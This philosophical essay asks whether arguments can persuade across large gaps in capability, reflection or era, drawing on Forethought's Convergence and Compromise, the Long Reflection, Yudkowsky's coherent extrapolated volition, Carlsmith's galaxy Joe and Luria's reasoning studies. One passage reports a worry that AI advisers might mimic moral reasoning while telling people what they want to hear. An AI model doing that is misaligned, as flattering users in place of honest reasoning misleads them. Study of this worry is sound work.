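# Whether Arguments Can Persuade Across Large Gaps in Capability or Reflection

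## The claim and the gaps it concerns

Persuasion is a change of view that comes from reasons the listener can weigh for themselves. Most of it happens between people who share many background beliefs and are about equally able to follow an argument. Philosophers who write about the far future have had to ask what happens when the two sides are very different. Someone who had thought about a moral question for a million years, or who had a far better mind than any human, might reach conclusions that we would also accept if we did the same thinking. Whether anyone could persuade us of those conclusions without our doing that thinking is a separate question, and several proposals for how humanity should work out what is valuable depend on the answer.

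In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of very advanced AI, Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill are sceptical that arguments can persuade across such gaps. They write that if an argument would change a person's view after millions of years of reflection with a much greater intellect, it does not follow that the argument is likely to change that view in a short time, with the person's actual mind. They make an exception for people who already strongly prefer to defer to their more reflective selves, which means adopting a conclusion because of who holds it, without grasping the reasons. Their only example is an attempt to explain online privacy to a Sumerian priest.

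Set out in steps, the reasoning runs as follows:

1. Some argument would change this person's view after millions of years of reflection with a much greater intellect.
2. The person in fact has a short time and an ordinary mind.
3. An argument's success under the first set of conditions gives little reason to expect success under the second.
4. The person has no strong prior wish to defer to the self who did the reflecting.
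5. So the first premise does not make it likely that the argument will change the person's view.

The conclusion depends almost entirely on the third premise, which Moorhouse and MacAskill support with the example of the priest and a general picture of how people treat moral questions. They do not estimate how long such an argument would be, and an argument can take much longer to find than to follow. Mathematicians may need centuries to find a proof that a student can follow in an afternoon, and most of the million years might likewise be spent on searching that the listener can skip. The premise holds to the extent that the listener needs to go through the reflection personally, picking up concepts along the way and trying the alternatives before giving them up. The conclusion allows that some arguments can persuade across the gap, and denies only that we may expect this one to do so because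 a better-placed version of the listener would accept it.

None of this requires belief in objective moral facts. In *Better Futures*, the series that includes the essay, MacAskill (2025) notes that antirealists can replace the realist's idea of a correct moral view with the preferences they themselves would have after some ideal process of reflection. Philosophers call the person who has completed this process the idealized self.

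### What the claim is for

An earlier essay in the series argued that only a narrow range of futures would capture most of the value humanity could achieve. If so, people probably won't reach one of those futures unless they try to. In the Forethought essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill therefore ask whether most people with power would come to an accurate view of what makes the future good, and would want to bring it about. The motive they have in mind is a wish to do what is best, whatever that turns out to be. A woman who helps the poor because she thinks it best lacks this motive if she would carry on unchanged after learning that something else was better.

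Superintelligence, meaning AI that far outstrips the best human minds, offers some hope of settling philosophical questions that humans cannot. Nick Bostrom has compared the most celebrated philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs, because they can barely do philosophy at all. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept much of this. They think much moral disagreement may rest on factual mistakes, or on reasoning errors that people would recognise once they were pointed out, and that AI advisers could correct both. They also expect that each person will be able to run billions of simulated reflections, each lasting the equivalent of millions of years.

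Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that extensive reflection would lead people to the same moral views. A footnote in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* models moral views as points that start together on a plane and move at random. The expected distance of any view from the start grows with the square root of time, and the expected distance between two views is √2 times as large. In this model, a hundred times as much reflection would leave two people ten times as far apart on average. The model assumes that nothing pulls the views in a common direction. Someone who believes in strong moral arguments would dispute that assumption, and Moorhouse and MacAskill say only that reflection may be partly random.

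People may also decline to adopt the views they would reach through reflection. You might suspect that after countless years of earnest thought you could no longer justify giving your partner's interests any special weight, and still buy them a birthday present. Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect, without citing a survey, that most people today would find the idea of reflecting on the good senseless, expect their present views to survive it, or find their idealized self alien and unattractive.

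One reply to the worry about alien advice is that the reflective self could take the person through the arguments instead of just handing down a recommendation. The claim about millions of years is the answer to this reply, and is one part of a longer argument. Moorhouse and MacAskill concede that the situation is less clear here. If the claim were false, and patient explanation usually worked, the worry about alien advice would lose much of its force. The worry about divergence would remain, because each person's idealized self might persuade them of something different. Moorhouse and MacAskill put more hope in bargains between groups with different values than in general agreement.

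### Three gaps

The claim involves a greater intellect and a very long time, and its illustration is a man from another age. These three differences need separate names.

A capability gap is a difference in what two reasoners can hold in mind, compute or notice. A strong chess player may leave a free pawn alone because of something nine moves ahead, while the friend she is playing loses track at the fourth move when she reads the sequence out. A reflection gap is a difference in how long and how well two reasoners have thought about a question, whatever their ability. Two sisters may be equally clever, but one has spent a year deciding whether their father can go on living alone, and the other only hears the decision over the phone. A historical gap is a difference in concepts, practices and accepted premises between people of different eras. A great-grandmother's letters may assume that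 a respectable family does not invite in a divorced neighbour, and she would find it more odd than difficult to be asked why.

The gaps can run in opposite directions. A gifted twelve-year-old may follow any argument faster than her grandfather but never have thought about what one owes to a dying friend. Wiblin and Harris (2018), in *Will MacAskill fears our descendants will probably see us as moral monsters*, the write-up of a podcast interview, recall that Immanuel Kant was an early advocate of universal democracy and international cooperation, but also denied women a place in civil society and ranked the races by moral worth. An undergraduate today rejects the last two opinions, despite being less able than Kant and having thought far less about ethics. The historical gap favours the student, while the gaps in capability and reflection favour Kant. A person's date of birth does not settle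 their moral views, however. In the same interview, MacAskill points to Jeremy Bentham, whose life overlapped with Kant's, and John Stuart Mill, who both argued for women's right to vote when this went against common sense.

Evidence about one gap is therefore weak evidence about another. Moral views have often changed between generations, but no listener has ever faced someone with a million years' head start. The gaps also need different remedies. The sister on the telephone needs a few long evenings, but that time would do little for the chess player's friend if the line is more than he can hold in his head.

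### Two proposals that need an answer

One proposal would deliberately create a very large reflection gap. Toby Ord's strategy for humanity in *The Precipice* (2020), as quoted in the forum post *what is existential security*, is first to reach a condition in which the risk of extinction or permanent collapse is low and stays low, then to hold a Long Reflection, and then to achieve humanity's potential. In his interview with Wiblin and Harris, MacAskill imagined perhaps 10 billion people spending 10,000 years debating what is of value before anyone settles the stars, a short delay for a species that might last billions of years. The EA Forum entry *Long reflection* lists suggested lengths from centuries to millions of years. It also records an objection by Felix Stocker and Robin Hanson. They argue that to remove nearly all risk of catastrophe, humanity would almost certainly have to make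 large, irreversible choices about world government, space and the enhancement of minds, which the reflection was supposed to precede.

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) proposes that a very powerful AI should work out what humankind would want on reflection and act on it. He imagines a man, Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A when the diamond is in box B. In one good sense Fred wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls this his volition. The coherent extrapolated volition of humankind is what people would wish if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and "had grown up farther together", so far as those wishes agree. Yudkowsky uses the term distance for how hard it would be to explain your volition to your present self. At short distance, you would readily agree once you heard the explanation. At medium distance, you would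 need extended education and argument before it became obvious in hindsight. At long distance, you would find it completely incomprehensible. He thinks that as distance grows, the case for bringing something about should weaken much faster than the case for preventing something. If our remote future selves would probably prize cheesecake for reasons that nobody now can grasp, that is a fair reason to stop people destroying cheesecakes but a poor reason to fill our lives with them. He describes these measures as ad hoc, but medium distance captures the problem well, because the listener could come to agree, given schooling that he or she may not have time for.

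Both proposals end in conclusions that living people would have to accept. If everyone took part in a long reflection throughout, no gap would open between the participants. But 10,000 years is some 400 generations, so each newcomer would have to take over the debate from people who had been at it for longer. If most people left the work to philosophers or to simulated selves, they would receive the conclusions without having done the reasoning.

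Yudkowsky expected the result to shock people. He imagined Americans of 1800 seeing the America of 2000, and thought even most abolitionists would recoil from interracial marriage. Both groups were ordinary humans, separated by two centuries. Yet he did not want the AI to win people over. He guessed that an AI that argued with humanity, or even displayed its reasoning, would do harm. He considered a "Last Judge" instead, one broad-minded person who would look at the outcome and answer yes or no.

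Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the idea, describes a difficulty with this. Ancient Greeks who looked at their own extrapolated wishes might be horrified to find no glorious deaths in combat and might overrule a sound result, but if they refused to look, they could not catch a mechanism that had gone wrong. One way around this is to get people to agree on the procedure before anyone knows the result, as two scientists who disagree about the mass of the electron can still agree to let experiment decide. This agreement is easier to get, but it covers only the method, and people may withdraw it when they see the answer.

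### Persuaded, deferring, manipulated or outlived

Suppose a conclusion comes from across one of these gaps, and fifty years later most people hold it. An example is Moorhouse and MacAskill's suggestion that if chickens feel pain and fear, killing some 200 million of them every day is a moral catastrophe. People may have weighed the evidence about pain and been persuaded that it outweighed what they had believed before. They may have deferred to a trusted adviser. Someone may have manipulated them with a message that worked on fear or vanity and would have worked equally well for the opposite conclusion. Or perhaps nobody changed their mind, and the people who disagreed died and younger people with other views took their place, a process that social scientists call cohort replacement.

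An opinion poll would give the same figure in all four cases, but people would respond differently if the argument turned out to contain a mistake. Those whom the argument persuaded can find the mistake, or understand it when someone points it out, and change their minds back. Those who deferred to an adviser will change their minds when the adviser does. Those who were manipulated have no particular reason to change their minds, because the argument was never the basis for their belief. The younger generation's response depends on how they came to hold the view, and knowing that the older generation has died doesn't help us find that out.

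Real changes of view often have several causes. The Forethought essay gives the example of the Mormon Church, which endorsed polygamy until the US government put it under intense pressure. In 1890 the church's president, Wilford Woodruff, announced a revelation against plural marriage, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. Government pressure started the change, members who obeyed because Woodruff was president were deferring to him, and people born long afterwards grew up with the new rule. Argument may also have persuaded some Mormons, but current Mormon opinion is not evidence that it did.

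Moorhouse and MacAskill also describe a case in which values spread without persuasion or coercion. People who care about the distant future may save more and have more children, until those who share their outlook hold most of the world's wealth. At the other extreme, they imagine ideas so potent that considering one makes a person likely to adopt it and unlikely ever to give it up. To that person, this would feel much like persuasion, since they considered the idea and agreed with it. Moorhouse, answering readers in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, thought it reasonable to worry that AI advisers might produce something that resembles moral reasoning but is closer to telling people what they want to hear. Developers can train a skill more easily when they have plenty of uncontroversial right answers, which they lack in ethics.

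A speaker who wants to persuade someone across one of these gaps first has to decide what counts as persuasion, or it will be hard to tell whether the listener was persuaded or just obeyed. The speaker then needs to find where the listener stops following the argument. The listener might lack a concept, reject a premise, or be unable to keep track of so many steps. The speaker can then estimate how long the full argument would be and whether it fits into a lifetime. That estimate helps the speaker choose whether to argue from what the listener already accepts, offer a proof that the listener can check without understanding it, or rework the result into an explanation. If none of these is feasible, the speaker can only ask for deference or wait for another generation. Someone also has to check the conclusion the listener reaches, because a skilful enough speaker could use most of these methods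 to argue for a false one.

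## Deciding what counts as being persuaded

When people disagree about a plain fact, it is easy to judge whether a change of mind was a success. If a driver hears on the radio that a bridge is shut and takes the tunnel instead, anyone who doubts her choice can go and look at the bridge. There is no agreed way to check claims about what is worth wanting. Even people who believe in moral facts disagree about what they are, so a speaker cannot prove that a listener changed sides for good reasons just by pointing to the truth of the conclusion. Many philosophers have instead looked for a standard that depends on the listener.

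### Reasons within the listener's reach

The best-known attempt comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams, whose *Internal and external reasons* (1981) separates two things people may mean when they tell someone that he has a reason to do something. They may mean that doing it would serve some motive he has, in which case the claim is false if he has no such motive. Or they may mean that he has the reason whatever he cares about. Williams calls these internal and external reasons, and he doubts that there are any external ones. *Internalism from the ethnographic stance* (Queloz, 2024) quotes his later formula, in which a person has a reason to act only if "a sound deliberative route" leads from their existing motives to the act.

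This is less restrictive than it sounds. Williams counts loyalties, emotional habits, ways of judging things and unselfish projects among a person's motives. He also holds that a desire based on a false belief doesn't give a person a reason to act. A man who wants a gin and tonic has no reason to drink petrol mixed with tonic, even if he thinks the petrol is gin. Deliberation can also do much more than find means to an end. You might work out how to fit two aims into one week, or what would make an evening entertaining. You might imagine a plan in more detail, perhaps because a friend urges you to, and find that you no longer want it.

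The listener also doesn't have to think about their own motives. A person who believes that every human being deserves equal consideration is thinking about human beings. Queloz compares motives to eyes, which let us see but don't appear in our field of vision. An argument for helping strangers can start from a listener's concern for others without mentioning it.

Williams's main example is Owen Wingrave, the hero of a Henry James story, whose family want him to join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life. If his family's speeches moved him to want a commission and to believe that family honour requires it, they would have changed both his mind and his motives. But Williams thinks the speeches would not show that he had been ignoring a reason all along. For that, Owen would have to reach his new view by deliberating correctly from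 motives he already had, and none of them could lead him there. Williams thinks the family can call Owen selfish or inconsiderate, but are bluffing if they call him irrational.

Many philosophers find this view too lenient toward people with bad motives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2008) illustrates the worry with Hitler. If people have reasons only when they have corresponding desires, and none of Hitler's desires counted against genocide, he had no reason not to order it. One can share this worry and still learn from Williams about persuasion. Even if Hitler had a reason that didn't depend on his desires, anyone trying to convince him of it by argument would have had to start from something he accepted or cared about.

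The reasoning that would persuade someone may be too long for them to complete. Williams considers a similar case, in which a man does not know some fact that would move him if he did. On Williams's view, we can say that he already has a reason only if the relevance of the fact is "fairly close and immediate". Otherwise we should say that he would have a reason if he knew. A traveller who does not yet know that her train is cancelled already has a reason to catch the bus. But if someone would give up eating meat after a million years of reflection, it is more natural on Williams's usage to say that he would have a reason to give it up than that he has one. Williams does not draw the line exactly. He thinks there is no fixed boundary between rational thought and inspiration or conversion, and he regards this vagueness as a merit of his view.

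A speaker persuades a listener only if the listener follows the reasoning that leads to the conclusion. A speaker who knows all of that reasoning can truthfully say, "You would agree with me if you went through it all," but this only tells the listener that there are reasons. Williams allows that people sometimes act because an authority they trust tells them there is some reason or other, but he treats such cases as secondary to acting on a reason one can identify. A listener who acts on the speaker's report is deferring to the speaker rather than being persuaded.

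Long processes of persuasion raise another difficulty, because a person's motives can change along the way. A woman joins a choir for company. She comes to care about the singing, then about getting it exactly right, and ten years later she leaves because the others sing flat. Each step makes sense to her when she takes it, but at the start she would have thought that leaving defeated the purpose of joining. We therefore need some way to say which long routes to a new view are good ones.

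### The better-informed self as judge

One old idea is to ask what a person would want if they knew everything relevant. *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer, 2011) shows how philosophers arrived at the modern version. What I want may not be good for me, since I might want a drug without knowing its long-term effects. So perhaps what is good for me is what I would want if I were informed. In 1979, Richard Brandt asked which desires would survive what he called cognitive psychotherapy, in which a person repeatedly and vividly brings the relevant facts to mind.

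But an informed person may want things that are no use to the uninformed one. Shemmer imagines a labourer with little schooling whose informed self has discovered the joy of proving theorems and longs for a hard mathematical problem. We learn little from this about what would be good for the labourer. A post by crazy88 and a co-author on the discussion forum LessWrong gives a converse example. Someone who wants to see a film has good reason to look up when it starts, but his fully informed self already knows and has no wish to look it up.

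In 1986 Peter Railton proposed that we treat a person's informed self as an adviser. On his account, a person's good is "what he would want himself to want" if he could consider his actual situation with full and vivid information and without errors of reasoning. An adviser who knows when a film starts has no need to look it up, but he can still want his uninformed counterpart to do so. Philosophers call such accounts ideal advisor theories. If such a theory were right, an argument would succeed when it brought the listener to want what the adviser wanted the listener to want, for reasons the listener could follow.

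David Enoch asks why anyone who thinks that desires make things valuable should want to improve the desires first. We replace a watch's battery because the time does not depend on what the watch reads. If it did, any reading would be correct and we could leave the old battery in. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, replies that information lets people see what they are really choosing. Ice-cream tasters clean their palates between flavours to find out what each is like, even though their favourite depends only on what they enjoy. By the same reasoning, a speaker helps the listener by showing what an option would be like. But some information may be impossible to take in without becoming a different person.

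In 1988, David Velleman found a problem with Brandt's word "vividly". The same facts may move people differently when presented as a table of figures, a story or a photograph, and the facts don't determine which presentation is right. Anyone who explains something has to choose a presentation, so even an honest speaker has some influence over how the listener responds.

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, concludes that the whole approach is unworkable. His argument, as crazy88 and the co-author present it, assumes that some lives can be judged only by living them, and that living one life may make it impossible to experience another without bias. An adviser might get around this by living the lives in turn, forgetting each before starting the next, and recovering all the memories at the end. But remembering a life from a changed point of view may be very unlike living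 it, and so many memories at once might drive the adviser mad. The adviser's outlook would also change over time, leaving the person with many advisers who disagreed. And an adviser who had known far better lives might see the ordinary person as we would see ourselves after a severe brain injury, and conclude that the person would be better off dead.

Connie Rosati doubts that a single mind could compare all the lives open to a person. Norlin's (1995) review of her paper illustrates this with a choice between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness. Only a certain sort of person can fully appreciate either one. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to be so changeable that they had no personality left to prefer one to the other.

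Rosati also questions the authority of the adviser, the person's informed self. For example, a woman might freely tell her friends about their faults, while her adviser understands how much this hurts them and wants her to stop. If the woman lacks empathy, she may be no more moved by this than someone who hates chocolate would be by the cravings of an imaginary self who loves it. Rosati is not sure how far this objection goes. According to Shemmer, she allows that a very different informed self could have authority as long as it addresses the concerns that led the person to seek a better view.

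Defenders have several replies. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, a 1997 thesis, counts people's ideals among their motives. If the tactless woman wishes she were kinder, she already has a motive that a kinder adviser can appeal to. Norlin suggests that full information could mean everything the person is capable of knowing, which might satisfy Rosati. The writer gwern, who surveys the debate in *Against utilitarianism*, challenges the assumption that the adviser must never make a mistake. He thinks it unfair to demand perfection of this moral system, since one can construct cases hard enough to defeat any of them. He also reports Stephen Campbell's proposal to compare lives in pairs and accept a roughly accurate ranking, and Anton Tupa's view that an adviser could assess a life from facts about it without taking the point of view of the person living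 it.

crazy88 and the co-author would replace the single adviser with a parliament. A computer would simulate many versions of the person, developed from different starting times and in different ways, and these would vote and trade with one another. No member would have to live every life, so the problem of amnesia disappears, and voting provides a way to settle disagreements. The members might still think their original better off dead. And because none of them would have lived every life, they could misjudge what they had missed. The post defends this on the ground that a method for finding out what someone values can be useful without being perfect, whereas a definition of value has to be right in every case.

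These replies are good defences of a theory of well-being, but they are less useful for showing how a speaker could persuade someone across a large gap. An adviser who knows only what the listener is capable of knowing will be easier to understand, but is no longer the reasoner with a million years' start and a much greater mind. The listener would still receive a parliament's verdict from outside, however advanced the parliament was.

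Shemmer asks what an adviser may fairly recommend. Suppose your informed self undergoes a religious conversion, which the evidence permits but does not require, and now wants you to convert too. You could reasonably refuse. Shemmer proposes that advisers should give only advice they could justify, at least in principle, to you or to someone you have good reason to trust. Otherwise it is an imposition rather than advice. The condition is lenient, because you need not be able to follow the justification yourself, but an adviser far enough ahead of you may still be unable to meet it.

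### The adviser who cannot explain

Joe Carlsmith imagines such an adviser in *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), an essay that Forethought cites. He had been inclined to let his idealized self settle what is valuable for him. But he points out that people talk about full information as if an ordinary human could have it after a little extra study, when a mind that had it would be more like a god. So he pictures a version of himself with a galaxy-sized brain, whom he calls galaxy Joe.

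Galaxy Joe shows Carlsmith his ideal world. Light bounces in complicated patterns between tiny mirrored machines, which are computing something that humans have no concept for. Galaxy Joe says it is a bit like happiness and tries an analogy with abstract jazz. When Carlsmith asks whether it is conscious, he says the closest short answer is probably no. Carlsmith can create this world or a world of happy puppies playing in the grass, and he begins to lean towards the puppies. Galaxy Joe tells him gravely that this would be a ridiculously serious mistake.

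Even if Carlsmith would agree after going through the process that produced galaxy Joe, he still has to decide whether he trusts that process. A robot with the goal of making paperclips written in one part of its program could check that a cleverer version of itself still had that goal. But humans have a tangle of desires, beliefs and habits, and the process was supposed to work out what these amount to. Carlsmith has no separate record of his values to compare with the result.

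Other ways of choosing the right process of reflection also have problems. Knowing all the facts is not enough, since a person who knows everything may still have conflicting aims. He could rely on his present opinions about how to reflect, but these may also conflict or be mistaken, and some people would choose a process that locked in their errors early on. He could ask which process he would approve of after reflection, but that is circular. Someone brainwashed into caring only about paperclips might well look back on the brainwashing as the moment he learned what matters. A convert's later gratitude is therefore weak evidence that the conversion was a good one.

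### Would it have worked for anything?

Carlsmith discusses a more promising criterion, for which he thanks Carl Shulman. If a method of persuasion would have worked whatever the content, that counts against it. If Bob, a fiery orator, can make an audience believe anything, including that two plus two is five, then people who leave his meeting with a new view of the good life should wonder whether they responded to the view or to Bob.

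The criterion counts against some attachments that we do not usually regard as suspect. For example, most people love the town where they grew up, but would have loved another town if they had grown up there. The criterion may also miss cases in which the content itself is harmful. Carlsmith imagines a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists, though it contains no falsehoods or direct errors of logic. An altruist learns that it would convert her too. It is unclear whether reading it would enlighten her or be a kind of brainwashing.

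To apply the criterion, suppose the same novelist had written an equally skillful book in praise of altruism. If that book would have converted egoists just as reliably, then the novelist's skill explains the conversions, and readers of either book should distrust their new convictions. If it would not have moved its readers, the egoist novel passes. It may deserve to pass, because it showed the altruist that she had been looking after others to avoid thinking about her own life. But it may instead have succeeded because egoism is a comfortable doctrine and she wanted to feel justified in keeping her money.

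The content produced the change in both cases, so the criterion cannot distinguish them. We want to know whether the part that moved her was a reason to become an egoist. Before she read the book, she would have said that relief at keeping her money was not a reason to do so. Afterwards she might say that it was an excellent one, since relief is good for her. Carlsmith leaves the case open. If there is no truth about value beyond what people would come to value, it is hard to see what could settle whether she was right before reading the book or after. The criterion is still useful for catching people like Bob, but passing it does not establish that anyone gained an insight.

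In the end, Carlsmith stops looking for a hypothetical self whose verdict he must accept. He treats his possible selves as candidate advisers and thinks he has to choose how much to listen to each. He is inclined to trust a ghostly version of himself that can go anywhere in space and time and has endless patience, but is not much cleverer than he is. When he imagines the ghosts copying themselves, altering their minds and building a civilisation, he trusts them less as they become harder to understand. Some conclusions still hold despite a great deal of disagreement among his possible selves. For example, if none of his plausible idealized selves would devote their lives to eating bricks, he would be making a mistake if he did so.

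### Would reflection end in the same place?

The claim that you would agree after a million years of thought suggests that all your possible reflections lead to one conclusion. In the Forethought essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that different people's reflections would lead to the same conclusion, and not only because views may drift at random. They argue that present agreement is a poor guide to later agreement because people mostly agree about things that are useful for almost any purpose. For example, someone who thinks a good life consists of pleasure and someone who thinks it consists of getting what one wants will both favour good health. But if each had the technology to perfect a life, the first may produce a state of unvarying bliss with hardly any desires in it, which the second may think is worth very little.

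If there are no moral facts independent of what people value, Moorhouse and MacAskill see no reason why everyone's reflection should lead to the same answers on the many points that an ethical view has to settle, which they call free parameters. Two people might both become classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, and still disagree about what happiness is, which experiences have the most of it and what kinds of brain produce it most efficiently. They might also reflect differently. One might give more weight to simple principles and the other to intuitions about cases, or one might be willing to move much further from her starting point. It would be odd to reject objective correctness in ethics and still insist that there is one correct way to reflect.

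Moorhouse and MacAskill think that if there are moral facts, people are more likely to come to agree about them but less likely to act on them. They expect the true morality to strike most people as strange, even alien. Some philosophers hold that anyone who sincerely judges an act wrong must be at least somewhat motivated not to do it. If so, people may avoid learning moral truths that would lead them to act against their own interests, much as they avoid lectures about giving to charity. Other philosophers think that someone can hold a moral belief without being motivated to act on it. If they are right, everyone might accept a moral truth without changing how they act.

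A realist can answer the worry about convergence by saying that something in the world might lead people to the same view when they reflect. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the arguments for the true view might be much stronger than the arguments for its rivals, or that having a good experience might itself incline a person to believe that it is good. They also think shared human nature is too weak to bring people to exactly the same view, so anything strong enough to make all humans agree would probably work on aliens and AIs as well. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Michael Smith expects agents with full information and no conflicting desires to end up wanting the same things wherever they started. Richard Joyce thinks the outcome would depend on their starting point.

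The realist can respond to the worry about motivation by saying that someone's refusal to listen does not show that the argument is weak. That is true, but it does not help a speaker who needs to be heard. The realist's proposals about convergence describe what might lead people to agree, but they do not show that anything does. The case against convergence is stronger if there are no moral facts, because agreement on so many details would then be a remarkable coincidence.

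The same doubt applies to a single listener. If his reflections could end in different places depending on what he read first or how much he trusted his intuitions, then "you would agree in the end" is true of some ways of reflecting and false of others, and a speaker could honestly say it after picking a favourable one. The claim would mean more if nearly all the ways of reflecting that the listener found reasonable led to the same conclusion. He would then have better grounds for deferring to that conclusion, though he would still not have the argument for it.

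### A test for particular cases

For judging whether somebody was persuaded, a few questions are more useful than a definition:

1. Can the listener explain how the new view follows from things he or she already believed or cared about?
2. Can the listener say what would count against it, without mentioning who else believes it?
3. Would the same method have worked as well for the opposite conclusion?
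4. Could the speaker have explained beforehand how the method works without spoiling its effect?
5. Does the listener still hold the view after hearing the best reply and having time to think about it?

A person who can answer no to the third question and yes to the others was probably persuaded, though the conclusion may still be false. Owen Wingrave fails the first question if only his family's speeches moved him. He probably fails the third too, since a family of pacifists could have made speeches just as moving. The woman who read the novel may do well on the first three, but the fourth is harder for her if the book would have stopped influencing her once someone explained that it worked by making selfishness feel like a relief.

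Galaxy Joe cannot get Carlsmith past the first question. He may be right about the mirrors, but he is asking Carlsmith to defer to him. Carlsmith should apply Shemmer's condition by looking for someone he has good reason to trust who can follow the justification.

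## Finding where the listener stops following

When galaxy Joe fails to explain his mirrors, Carlsmith can't tell what has gone wrong. Carlsmith may lack a concept he could learn in a year, be unwilling to reason about a case so far outside his experience, or understand every word but care about different things. The explanation may also be too much for a human brain. The speaker needs to know which it is because the remedies differ. A listener who doesn't know the vocabulary needs definitions rather than another assurance that the conclusion follows, but definitions won't help someone who rejects a premise.

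### Missing facts and concepts

Contributors to LessWrong use the term inferential distance for the number of steps and concepts a listener still needs in order to follow an argument. In their example, a physicist who had never heard of the theory of evolution would need only the evidence for it, since she already knows what evidence is, prefers simple theories and expects nature to be orderly. Someone with no scientific background would have to learn all of that first, and one short conversation probably wouldn't be enough.

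Yudkowsky, in *Expecting Short Inferential Distances* (2007), argues that speakers and listeners both underestimate inferential distance. When an explanation fails, he says, the speaker has usually gone back one step when the listener needed two or more. In his example, a biologist tells a layman that evolution is the simplest explanation. Scientists consider that a very strong point because they grew up on stories of Newton and Einstein. The layman finds it only mildly interesting, because simplicity has never helped him fix a car. The biologist decides that nonscientists are idiots, and the layman decides that the biologist is infatuated with his own ideas.

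Yudkowsky traces the mistake to prehistory. Our ancestors lived in bands of at most 200 people, without writing, and shared nearly all their background knowledge. Someone who found an oasis had to say where it was, but not what an oasis was or why one should drink water. In such a band, a person who made a claim with no visible support was probably lying or stupid, and Yudkowsky thinks we still react to unsupported claims as if this were true. He offers no experiment to support this history, but the mistake itself is familiar. For example, a doctor may tell a patient that her test is negative, forgetting that "negative" sounds like bad news.

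A speaker far ahead of her listener sounds mad if she leaves out steps and condescending if she warns that there are a dozen to go. She may also not know which steps to include. Yudkowsky explores this problem in an earlier thought experiment, *Archimedes's Chronophone* (2007), about a telephone to ancient Syracuse that transmits ways of thinking rather than words. If you tell Archimedes that women should have the vote, he hears advice to install a virtuous tyrant, because you are repeating what your culture recommends and the telephone substitutes the equivalent from his. A careful case for equality before the law becomes a careful case for the privileges of wealthy male landowners. When a reader suggested teaching him calculus, Yudkowsky replied that Archimedes would hear some mathematics already well known in his day, perhaps Pythagoras's musical harmonics. But if you have seriously doubted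 your own culture's methods, Archimedes will hear equally serious doubts about his.

Yudkowsky made up the rules of the telephone, so they aren't evidence of what Archimedes could have understood. He allows that in a direct conversation you might have persuaded Archimedes that slavery was wrong. The thought experiment is more useful for what it shows about the speaker. The first people to turn against slavery did not start out looking for arguments against it, and whatever changed their minds may be very different from the arguments that occur to someone who has always opposed it. People who inherited a conclusion have never lacked the ideas that support it, so they have trouble noticing when a listener lacks them. A reflective self that had worked out the conclusion would notice more easily, as long as it remembered what it used to think.

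### Missing habits of reasoning

A listener can know what every word means and still decline to draw the conclusion. The classic evidence comes from Alexander Luria, a Soviet psychologist who led expeditions to Central Asia in 1931 and 1932 (Khan, 2014, *On One Expedition for the Study of Cognitive Processes*). The Soviet state was collectivising farms and opening village schools, and Luria wanted to know whether people's thinking changed along with their work. In *The Making of Mind*, he describes five groups, ranging from illiterate women in remote villages to women who had entered a teachers' school after two or three years of study. The interviewers chatted with people in tea houses and around campfires, and gradually introduced the problems as if they were riddles.

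In one riddle, an interviewer told a villager of 37 that all bears in the far north, where there is snow, are white, and that Novaya Zemlya is in the far north, and then asked what colour the bears there are. The villager answered that there were different sorts of bears, and that he had seen a black one and never any others. When the interviewer asked what the words of the riddle implied, the villager said that only someone who had been there could answer. He added that if a man of sixty or eighty had seen a white bear and told people about it, they could believe him. A young Uzbek who was listening then said that, from the interviewer's words, the bears there must be white.

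Luria thought that people like this villager mistrusted any premise that did not come from their own experience, and heard general statements as reports of particular cases. They then took the premises as unconnected remarks. Some could not even repeat them. After hearing that precious metals do not rust and that gold is a precious metal, one man recalled only two questions, whether precious metals rust and whether gold does. Yet Luria found that the same people reasoned well about things they knew. Those with a little schooling gave the expected answers at once.

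The villager's replies are logical. He had a sensible rule about whom to believe, and a stranger's riddle did not meet it. Luria thought that schooling and collective work had given people new modes of thought. In his *Foreword* (1976) to the English edition of Luria's study, Cole proposes a milder interpretation. He suspects that people already had these modes and learned to apply them to the sort of problem a psychologist sets. Soviet critics objected on political grounds, complaining in 1934 that the findings could be read as an insult to the people Luria had visited. His book on the expeditions did not appear in the Soviet Union until 1974.

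A later experiment supports Cole. *Reasoning From Unfamiliar Premises* reports on two groups of adults, one illiterate and unschooled and the other with limited schooling. When given little prompting, both groups answered from everyday experience, as Luria's villagers had. When the experimenters asked them to imagine that the premises were about a distant planet, both groups reasoned accurately and justified their answers from the premises. They could evidently reason this way already and only needed to know that the problem required it.

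Luria could not separate the effects of reading from those of school, because the people he met had usually learned to read in classes. Scribner and Cole (1978), in *Literacy without Schooling*, could separate them by studying the Vai of Liberia, who have their own script and taught it to one another without schools. Some 20 to 25 per cent of the men could read and write it. In tests of more than 700 Vai adults, people with more years of schooling scored better on sorting and reasoning, but people who knew the Vai script did not. The script did help with tasks close to its uses. Men who wrote letters in it were much better than nonliterate men at explaining a board game to someone who had never seen it, which, like writing a letter, requires thinking about what the other person doesn't know. On every task, though, some nonliterate people scored high.

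Some differences don't disappear when the experimenter rephrases the question. Kroupin, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *The cultural construction of "executive function"*, gave standard tests of mental control to 283 children in Britain, in Bolivia and in a rural region on the Namibia-Angola border. In one test, children repeated lists of unrelated words. More than a third of the British children could repeat more than four words, compared with only 7 of the 207 other children, who were older on average. Many children with little or no schooling never managed to repeat a list backwards, even after several explanations with examples. Kroupin and colleagues think that people may need techniques such as rehearsing the words to remember more than four, and that some cultures may never give children a reason to learn these techniques. They have not confirmed that schooling is the cause. They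 also point out that ten-year-olds who did badly on the tests were looking after livestock and younger siblings.

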